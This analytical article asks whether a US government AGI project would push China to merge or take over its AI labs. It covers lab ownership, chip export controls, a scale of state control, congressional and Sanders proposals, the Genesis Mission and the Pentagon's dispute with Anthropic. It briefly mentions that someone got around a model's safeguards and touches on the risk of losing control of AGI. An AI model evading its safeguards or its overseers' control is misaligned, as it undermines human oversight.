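# Would a US government AGI project lead China to consolidate its AI labs?

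## The labs, the governments and the degrees of state control

In November 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. The proposal raised the question of whether the Chinese government would respond to a US government AGI project by merging China's leading AI companies, taking them over, or tying them more closely to the state.

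People who favor an American project mostly want it to secure a lead. That lead could shrink if the project pushed Beijing to pool the chips and researchers now spread across rival Chinese companies, or grow if the pooling went badly and the best researchers quit. People who oppose the project often warn that it would start a race between governments. That warning is weaker if China would carry on much as before, or if it would merge its labs anyway for domestic reasons. Both camps tend to assume that if China responded, it would copy the American project, but it could respond in other ways.

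A government AGI project here means a program in which a state funds and directs the building of AGI, either through contracts with companies or in its own facilities. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 under a single general, Leslie Groves, but private contractors did much of the work. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford for a fee of one dollar above its costs, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. People who use "Manhattan Project" as shorthand for nationalization tend to forget that the government owned the plants and directed the work but left the contractors in private hands.

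### Who owns the labs

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four are in private hands, though their ownership structures are quite different.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and OpenAI says that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The foundation held only about 26 percent of the equity after the October 2025 reorganization, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 percent at that time, and later funding rounds may have diluted both. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, all in nonvoting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google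 will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through one special share. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent. xAI is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and where Musk holds 84 percent of the votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

China has more competing labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are young companies built around AI models, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet firms that train their own. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public. Several of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

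DeepSeek is the Chinese lab that Americans most often have in mind, and its ownership has been changing fast. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). In June 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) described a first outside funding round that left Liang firmly in charge and still telling investors that the goal was AGI. A second round followed in October. The Information broke the details in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 智东西 reported them in Chinese in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Nearly 30 investors, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, put in 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). State-owned investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round. These percentages are shares of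 the money raised, not of the company.

### Chips and the export controls

American labs have far more computing power than Chinese labs. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. China was second with 15 percent.

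American export controls are part of the reason. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the US Commerce Department to sell chips above a set performance level to Chinese buyers. The rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, which include nearly all advanced chips. The controls had less effect at first than Beijing feared. A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, attributes this to stockpiling by Chinese firms and to Nvidia's decision to design new chips that stayed just inside the limits. Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China if the US government took a 25 percent fee on the sales (Fortune, 2026).

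AI chips are still scarce in China. According to 智东西, the price there of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months when DeepSeek was raising its second round, more than five times the price in most countries. This scarcity makes merging the labs look attractive in theory, because a single lab could do larger training runs with a given stock of chips than seven or more companies could by splitting it.

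### How Beijing ordinarily deals with private technology firms

The Chinese party-state can force companies to change course without owning them. During the tech crackdown of 2020 to 2022, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and opened a security investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State bodies also acquired board seats at some firms. In the same period, regulators issued a rule requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms with the government.

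Beijing can also loosen its control. In April 2023, regulators published draft rules for generative AI that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars objected in print, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. The Carnegie Endowment sees these swings as a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. If that is right, it counts against the expectation that an American leap would make Beijing seize its labs, because a leap would make China feel behind. However, the pattern is based on only a few policy shifts since 2017, and it mostly concerns regulation of content and business conduct. A government could relax those rules and still concentrate chips and money in fewer hands.

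In ordinary times the state uses less drastic methods. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) summarizes them with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Central and local governments plan the power supply, the data centers and the training of engineers, and companies compete using these resources. The state also applies informal pressure, such as guiding state-linked data centers away from Nvidia's products. This mixture of licensing, procurement, allocation of computing power, minority stakes and quiet instruction is usually called "state steering". Provinces and cities also compete with one another for AI firms, so merging the labs would hurt some local governments as well as some companies.

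### A scale of state control

Strictly speaking, nationalization means the state takes full or controlling ownership of a company. In debates about AI labs, the word often refers to much weaker forms of state control. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, proposes a sequence of stages for the United States that begins with visibility and ends with seizure. Adding part-ownership to that sequence gives five degrees of state control.

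1. Visibility. The state learns what a lab is building, through mandatory reports or tests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results and disclose large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so movement along the scale can go backwards.

2. Conditional permission. The state gets a say over whether, when and to whom a lab releases a model. In June 2026 the US government had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily restricted, because officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem limited and the broad restriction unjustified.

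3. Operational integration. The lab does classified work, or the state has first call on its models or hardware. Reports in June 2026 had the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. The Cairo Review found no evidence of comparably deep military involvement by Chinese labs, which is the reverse of what many Americans assume.

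4. Part-ownership. The state holds shares. China's national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek in each of its two rounds. The US government has taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM, as Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted, but in mid-2026 American stakes in the frontier labs were still only an idea. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half of each company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated 5 percent, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

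5. Full takeover. The state owns the company and runs it or appoints the people who do. Britain did this in 1971 with the aero-engine business of Rolls-Royce, after the company had gone bankrupt. By mid-2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had done it to a frontier lab.

Soft nationalization, the middle of this scale, means that the state gains decisive say over a lab's models, releases or computing power while the company stays in private hands. A veto over releases counts as decisive, but a duty to file reports does not. The Cairo Review uses the term more loosely. It describes soft nationalization in the United States as "already underway" and counts reporting rules as early steps. Forecasts of soft nationalization may therefore not be comparable if they use different definitions.

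### Ownership, control and consolidation

The scale is flawed because its fourth degree does not really involve more state control than the third. A government that owns 5 percent of a company and has no vote has less power over it than a government that can delay its next release. Ownership, control and consolidation are separate things. Consolidation means bringing several labs' staff, computing power or research under one direction, with or without a change of owner.

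Owning a large share of a lab does not always bring control of it. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic but have no votes, while the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI with roughly a quarter of the equity. Amazon and Google still have leverage over Anthropic because they supply its computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's services by 2033 and $110 billion on Amazon's by 2036, and it warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may put their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's competitors, first. A government that allocates chips would also have this kind of leverage, even if it owned no shares.

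States can likewise hold shares without giving orders. When Washington took its stake in Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At DeepSeek, investors in the first round had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their voting rights and lock up their shares for five years. Only the national AI fund was exempt. Its 1 billion yuan was less than 1 percent of the second round, so if the Chinese state has gained a say in how DeepSeek is run, that exemption may matter more than the 27 percent. The rest of the state money came from bodies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, which have commercial reasons to invest in the country's best-known AI company.

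Even more often, governments give orders to companies without owning shares in them. Washington owned no part of Anthropic when it intervened over Fable 5, and Beijing stopped Ant's listing without having to buy the company. Export controls are also orders of this kind, in this case to Nvidia.

A state can also merge laboratories without buying them. Los Alamos drew physicists from universities across the United States, while the universities kept their own management. Japan's chip program of 1976 to 1980 is a closer parallel to the AI labs. The trade ministry got five competing electronics companies to send engineers to a joint laboratory, but the companies remained separate and kept competing in the market. Beijing could do something similar with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba without changing who owns them. It could also buy a tenth of every Chinese lab without consolidating them, leaving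 them all to compete for customers.

### What would count as a mirror image

A mirror-image response is a Chinese move that matches the American one in both the degree of state control, on the scale above, and the kind of arrangement. If the US government bought a tenth of each American lab, the mirror image would be Chinese state stakes of similar size across the Chinese labs. If it put the American labs' researchers and chips under one director, the mirror image would be a single Chinese project under one director. China could also respond, possibly on a large scale, by giving domestic chipmakers more money, tightening rules on releasing open-weight models, spying more on American labs or offering to negotiate, but none of these would be a mirror image.

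The idea that China would copy the United States has little use at the lowest degrees of state control, because China acted first. Its registration rule for recommendation algorithms dates from March 2022 and its regulation of generative AI from July 2023, both earlier than Biden's reporting order. Copying becomes a meaningful possibility at higher degrees of control, where the United States might do something that China has not already done.

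Similar moves by the two governments are also weak evidence that one caused the other. In June 2026 Trump was talking about public stakes in American AI companies, and by October the Chinese state's share of DeepSeek's fundraising had jumped from 2 to 27 percent. But the reported reasons for doubling the size of the round were the rising price of Nvidia's chips and fear that an AI bubble might burst, and both would have applied if Trump had never raised the subject. American export controls have contributed a good deal to those chip prices, so US policy may still be part of the cause, but the controls began two years before the commission asked for a Manhattan Project.

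## American calls for a government AGI project

The call for a "Manhattan Project-like" program came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000 to study what trade with China means for American national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its 12 members. The commission holds hearings, receives classified briefings and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations. It can only advise, since it has no money to hand out and no authority over any company or agency.

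In 2024 the commission made 32 recommendations and put the AGI program first among the ten it considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report, but it was nearly 800 pages long, so their votes do not prove that all of them cared about AGI. The idea came from one commissioner, Michael Kuiken, who told Axios (2025) that he had proposed it to his colleagues.

### What the commission asked for

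USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called on Congress to set up and fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI inconsistently, as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains but that would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A program could meet the first standard and still be years from meeting the second.

The commission then made two specific recommendations, the first of which was that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies mostly get their money one year at a time, but a data center takes several years to plan, power and build. A company with a multiyear contract can fund construction by borrowing against the government's promise to pay.

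The second step was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in the AI supply chain. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Biden later used for his reporting rules. Suppliers must fill orders rated DO before ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX before both. They generally cannot refuse a rated order for something they normally sell, and they must pass the rating on to their own suppliers. If the project ordered transformers for a data center, the manufacturer would move that order to the front of the queue and place its own DX orders for the steel. A DX rating would help AI programs get resources but not funding, because it only determines who gets delivery first. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, nevertheless described it as a way of giving them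 top funding and resources.

The DX rating is the most coercive part of the recommendation. Advanced AI chips are scarce, so a large DX order for them would delay deliveries to every lab outside the program. Washington could therefore concentrate computing power without buying a stake in any company. But the commission referred to more than one leading company, and it did not ask them to merge or give up their independence. Its proposal amounts to operational integration, the third of the five degrees of state control described earlier. The Chinese equivalent would be state contracts with several labs and priority access to chips, rather than a merger of DeepSeek with Alibaba.

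The recommendation has no budget figure. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The recommendation also does not specify who would own the resulting models, who would direct the work, or what the program would do if it built a system it could not control. Nor did the commission address how Beijing would react to Congress funding a race against it, even though the commission's whole subject is China.

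### The commissioners' defense

One argument for the program came from Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then also advising the chief executive of the software company Palantir. He told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". On this view, the United States would be joining a race that had already started.

In February 2025, Kuiken argued that the United States should be the first mover whatever China was doing. He told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This precautionary argument is easier to defend than Helberg's because it requires no evidence about Chinese plans. It is also harder to limit, because if a lack of evidence is no reason to hold back, it is difficult to say what evidence would be.

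Kuiken said that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had relied on contracts with industry, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was worried about complacency while China "surged ahead", not about the Trump administration's light approach to regulation.

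The interview took place shortly after DeepSeek startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. Schriver thought the timing was useful for an administration considering tighter export controls. In the published interview, which Axios condensed, neither he nor Kuiken discussed what China would do if Congress took their advice.

### Was China racing?

The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the recommendation on the day it appeared, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence behind Helberg's claim and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its focus is on industries, applications and an AI sector worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely considered ordinary ambitions for industrial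 growth. He did not rule out that China was racing.

Lovely also listed factual errors. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. It turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

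The errors are embarrassing but have little bearing on what Beijing intends. The missing evidence is a more serious problem, although the public report may not include everything the commission's members knew, because they get classified briefings and put some of what they learn in a classified annex. Still, the public findings are evidence against a crash program. The commission found that the United States leads in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China is progressing rapidly, with "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models. Helberg's claim holds up better for companies than for the government. DeepSeek's founder says that his goal is AGI, but that does not make the company's work a national program.

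Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Lovely with a report from the physicist Steve Hsu, who had been meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu has long been optimistic about Chinese science, so it was surprising that he found no interest in an AI arms race. People he met were confident that China could follow a few years behind and make the money, and nobody wanted to propose a billion-dollar training run without explicit enthusiasm from China's top leaders. But Hsu also thought that Chinese science was extremely good at follow-up work once it had a clear target and government orders.

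Gwern then asked what the United States would do after winning. In Gwern's scenario, every other country learns from an American AGI that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it. Xi Jinping realizes he has made a huge strategic mistake and declares a national emergency, and China has its own AGI within about a year. The United States would have that year to do something decisive, and Gwern could not think of anything both effective and acceptable. The atomic bomb was a precedent, because American success ensured the Soviet Union would want one too.

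This is the most explicit prediction of a Chinese response in the early debate over the recommendation. In Gwern's version, Beijing reacts to an American success, and an announcement or appropriation might not be enough to provoke it. Hsu's remark about clear targets suggests that funding alone might be enough, since a funded American project would give Chinese officials the kind of target he described. His impressions are also two years old and secondhand. Investors have just put $15.8 billion into one Chinese lab, so the country is no longer as relaxed about AI as it was when he visited, although most of that money did not come from the state.

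### What became of the recommendation

The commission prioritized other things in its next two reports. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations. An AGI program is not among the published recommendations in its ten priorities or its chapter on Chinese innovation. The commission instead wanted a national goal in quantum computing by 2030, support for biotechnology and a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. It also proposed that Chinese customers be allowed to rent the more powerful exportable AI chips only through the cloud, and not to buy them.

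In 2025, the commission proposed a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would operate. This plan resembles the Manhattan Project more closely than the commission's AGI program does, because DuPont ran the reactors at Hanford under the same arrangement.

The commission may not have dropped AGI in 2025, because one of its ten priorities is secret. The commission has disclosed only that it concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, which could mean AGI or something else. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff working paper from March, still used the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary. However, the paper's argument makes a race to AGI look less decisive. Open-weight models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can use them widely and collect industrial data that American companies do not have. China could then build an advantage in AI even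 if export controls kept its labs from training the best models.

Kuiken's emphasis seems to have moved in the same direction. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (*刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, 2026), he told Reuters in August 2026 that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy. The commission had just warned that American companies had nearly run out of training data on the open internet, while China was systematically gathering data from its businesses and physical industries.

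Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the AGI program to Axios, had become USCC's chair and vice chair by the time its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18. The report has chapters on data and on the "AI stack", from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), covers chips, Chinese open-weight models and data but does not mention an AGI program, though a short news item may leave things out. One new proposal pursues the aim of the DX rating by other means. It would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans needed.

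The commission may be less worried about losing. In 2026 it reported that China's shortage of computing power was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). A government that thinks its controls are working has less reason to start a crash program.

### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

The commission never explained why the state had to be involved when private companies were already spending enormous sums on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner had offered an explanation in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, five months before the 2024 report. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him that spring. He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI and thought it should.

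Aschenbrenner's essay starts by projecting the combined growth in computing power and gains from better algorithms, and concludes that AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible. Companies could then run millions of copies of an AI researcher, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, around the end of the decade.

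Aschenbrenner then argued that superintelligence would be decisive in war. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with perhaps a twenty-year lead in technology routed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. Once officials understood this, he thought, they would not leave superintelligence to a startup, just as they would not have left the atomic bomb to one. He expected them to notice slowly and then move very fast, as governments did with Covid in early 2020, and he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

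He welcomed such a project mostly for reasons of security and accountability. He thought the labs could not protect their models and research secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that only a government could provide the vetting and secure sites to do so. A private chief executive in command of superintelligence might answer to nobody, while a president answers to Congress, the courts and voters, and already has a chain of command for nuclear weapons. A project with a safe lead could also spend some months making its systems controllable, which companies in a close race with one another or with China could not do.

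Aschenbrenner thought the government could work through defense contracts or a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies, without seizing the labs. But he expected the leading labs to merge into the project, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred key researchers to move to a secure site. This would be full consolidation, well beyond the commission's proposal, and China would have to merge its own labs to copy it.

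His argument relies heavily on his assumptions about China. He believed that China could compete despite the export controls, because it could already make usable AI chips, could build power plants faster than the United States and could steal whatever algorithms it lacked. He also assumed that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and that it would make an all-out effort once it did. Because he expected the technology itself to trigger that effort, he saw an American project as a way to stay ahead of a Chinese mobilization that was coming anyway. He gave little attention in the essay to the possibility that the project might cause the mobilization or bring it forward. He proposed that the United States, late in the process and with its lead secure, offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses.

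The argument is weakest in its claim that China's leaders would come to take AGI seriously in any case. Aschenbrenner inferred this from the stakes and had little direct evidence of how they thought about AGI. If he is right, an American project would provoke only what would have happened anyway. If he is wrong, or right only about the long run, the project could be what convinces them. It would be hard to hide, because Congress would have to appropriate vast sums and several hundred well-known researchers would stop publishing and relocate. Chinese analysts could infer from these signs, without espionage, that the US government thought AGI was close.

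### Public ownership in 2026

The ownership proposals of 2026 were mainly about who would profit from AI and who would have a say in it, and they had little to do with China.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the tax would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales. Fortune (2026) objected that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Sanders answered that the public could not lose money on the shares: "We're not buying it. We're getting it."

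*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests a 5 percent annual dividend, or a little over $1,000 for every American. For a half share to be worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion at the time, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026), and OpenAI at about $850 billion. Most of the fund's value would therefore have to come from other companies, presumably the AI businesses of the big technology firms.

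Sanders wanted control as well as dividends. A commission of seven, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would hold voting shares and could use them to block decisions it thought harmful. With half the votes in each company, it could stop almost anything that needs a majority of shareholders, which brings the bill close to nationalization. But the bill would split the industry up rather than consolidate it. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, within 90 days according to Thomson Reuters, and Sanders's summary includes no provision for merging labs. If China copied the bill, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other labs would remain separate companies, each half-owned by the state.

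He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth should benefit humanity. The press release adds that Americans must be able to slow AI down, which is nearly the opposite of what Kuiken and Aschenbrenner wanted from the state. The release does not mention China, and the omission is more noticeable because proposals to slow American labs usually draw the objection that Chinese labs would catch up. The bill's prospects look poor. Four days after its introduction it still had no number, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

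President Trump spoke in favor of public stakes in AI companies in the same month. According to the Online Citizen, he described a government share as almost a partnership with the public, which is closer to Sanders's motive than to the commission's. The Next Web (2026) judged that Sanders's bill went further than anything from the White House or Silicon Valley. Trump's remarks concerned the American public's share of the gains rather than China's response, and they did not amount to a bill. If he had small holdings in mind, China had no need to copy him, because its national AI fund had already invested in DeepSeek.

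OpenAI made its own proposal in April 2026 for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income, as Quartz (2026) reported. These plans would cost the companies much less than half their stock and leave them in charge.

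A profit-sharing plan could come to serve national security once the state holds the shares. Sanders designed his commission to protect workers and the public, but a later president could nominate members who cared more about beating China, and they would have the same votes. Officials in Beijing would have to judge the power Washington had acquired as well as its stated reasons. A fund with half the votes in every American lab would worry them more than a nonvoting stake of 5 percent, even if both paid dividends to the same citizens.

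Nationalization has also been proposed for study as a safety measure. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, circulated a discussion draft of a broad federal AI law. It included a plan from a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and prepare options for Congress, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The provision was meant to prevent or manage superintelligence, not to share profits or win a race, and it did not address China's response. A discussion draft has no legal standing until a member of Congress introduces it, and even if enacted, this one would only have required a study of nationalization.

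The administration had resisted a different kind of state backing the year before. In November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for data centers. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. Sacks was objecting to a rescue, but his reasoning also applies to public shareholding, since a government that has invested in a lab has a motive to keep it from failing. He was also relying on competition between several labs to keep the United States ahead. If the American advantage comes from that competition, China would give up the benefits of competition among its own labs by merging them in response to an American project.

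## How far Washington has moved toward state control

While the commission and Congress produced proposals, the Trump administration took several actions. The labs were free to refuse most of them, but not the two harshest, which were both taken against Anthropic.

### The Genesis Mission

In the same month that Sacks ruled out a bailout, Trump launched the closest thing the United States has to a government AI project. His executive order of November 24, 2025 created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reprints in full, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The comparison partly reflects the history of the department and its national laboratories, which grew out of that project.

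The order does not mention AGI, and its aim is narrower than the comparison suggests. It directs the department to put federal scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers on one platform, train models for particular sciences there, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in a day. Another will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), the mission had 297 research projects under way after a year and aims to double American scientific productivity and impact within a decade.

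The Genesis Mission requires very little of companies. Its deadlines apply to the energy secretary and other officials, while private partners join by agreement. No lab has to hand over a model, share its training plans or delay a release. By November 2026, about 70 organizations had joined the mission's consortium, and industry had pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). That pledge is less than a sixth of what DeepSeek raised in its second round. Under the commission's plan, the government would instead have paid the labs through multiyear contracts.

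Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion of their own, but Congress has been reluctant to add to it. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft in November allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, but as of November 23 Congress had passed nothing for the new fiscal year. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and did not need donations from its contractors.

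Genesis barely reaches "visibility" on the five-degree scale of state control. The government may learn something about the labs' models by using them, but it gains no right to inspect them and no say over what the labs build next.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to get much more from Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

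These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a supplier could set any conditions.

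In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would mean Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act would mean it is essential.

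Hegseth chose the first. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. The second measure was more dangerous for Anthropic because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are military contractors. Taken literally, his announcement forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

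The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and it got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in the spring and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no legal authority for the contractor boycott. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying the designation, had emailed Anthropic two days after the date on the memo to say that a deal was "very close".

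Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the military's problem, because commanders can't be sure a critical technology will be available when they need it if the supplier reserves control over its lawful uses. The Pentagon could reasonably choose another supplier for this reason, but it is a poor reason to stop an airline that sells seats to the army from using Claude to answer customers.

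The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Those worries apply to every large AI model, so the ruling may give the Pentagon a way to exclude any lab it distrusts.

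Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that American companies would otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. Until the courts rule otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of sensitive systems it buys, but it cannot make its contractors boycott the company.

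Hegseth was seeking operational integration, the third degree of control, on the state's terms. He ended up with less of it, because when Anthropic would not give the military everything it wanted, he responded by ending the military's use of the lab. He could do this because he had alternatives. He told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. If Washington had merged the labs into one project, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier, and Hegseth might well have invoked the Defense Production Act.

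### Mythos and voluntary testing

The government was soon working with Anthropic again. On April 7, 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, the company announced Mythos, a new model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could use that ability to break into systems, so Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave Mythos to selected organizations for defensive work, such as repairing their systems before an attack, in a program called Project Glasswing.

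Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using the model. Less than two months earlier, Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin's preliminary order had suspended that ban, but it did not require agencies to use Mythos.

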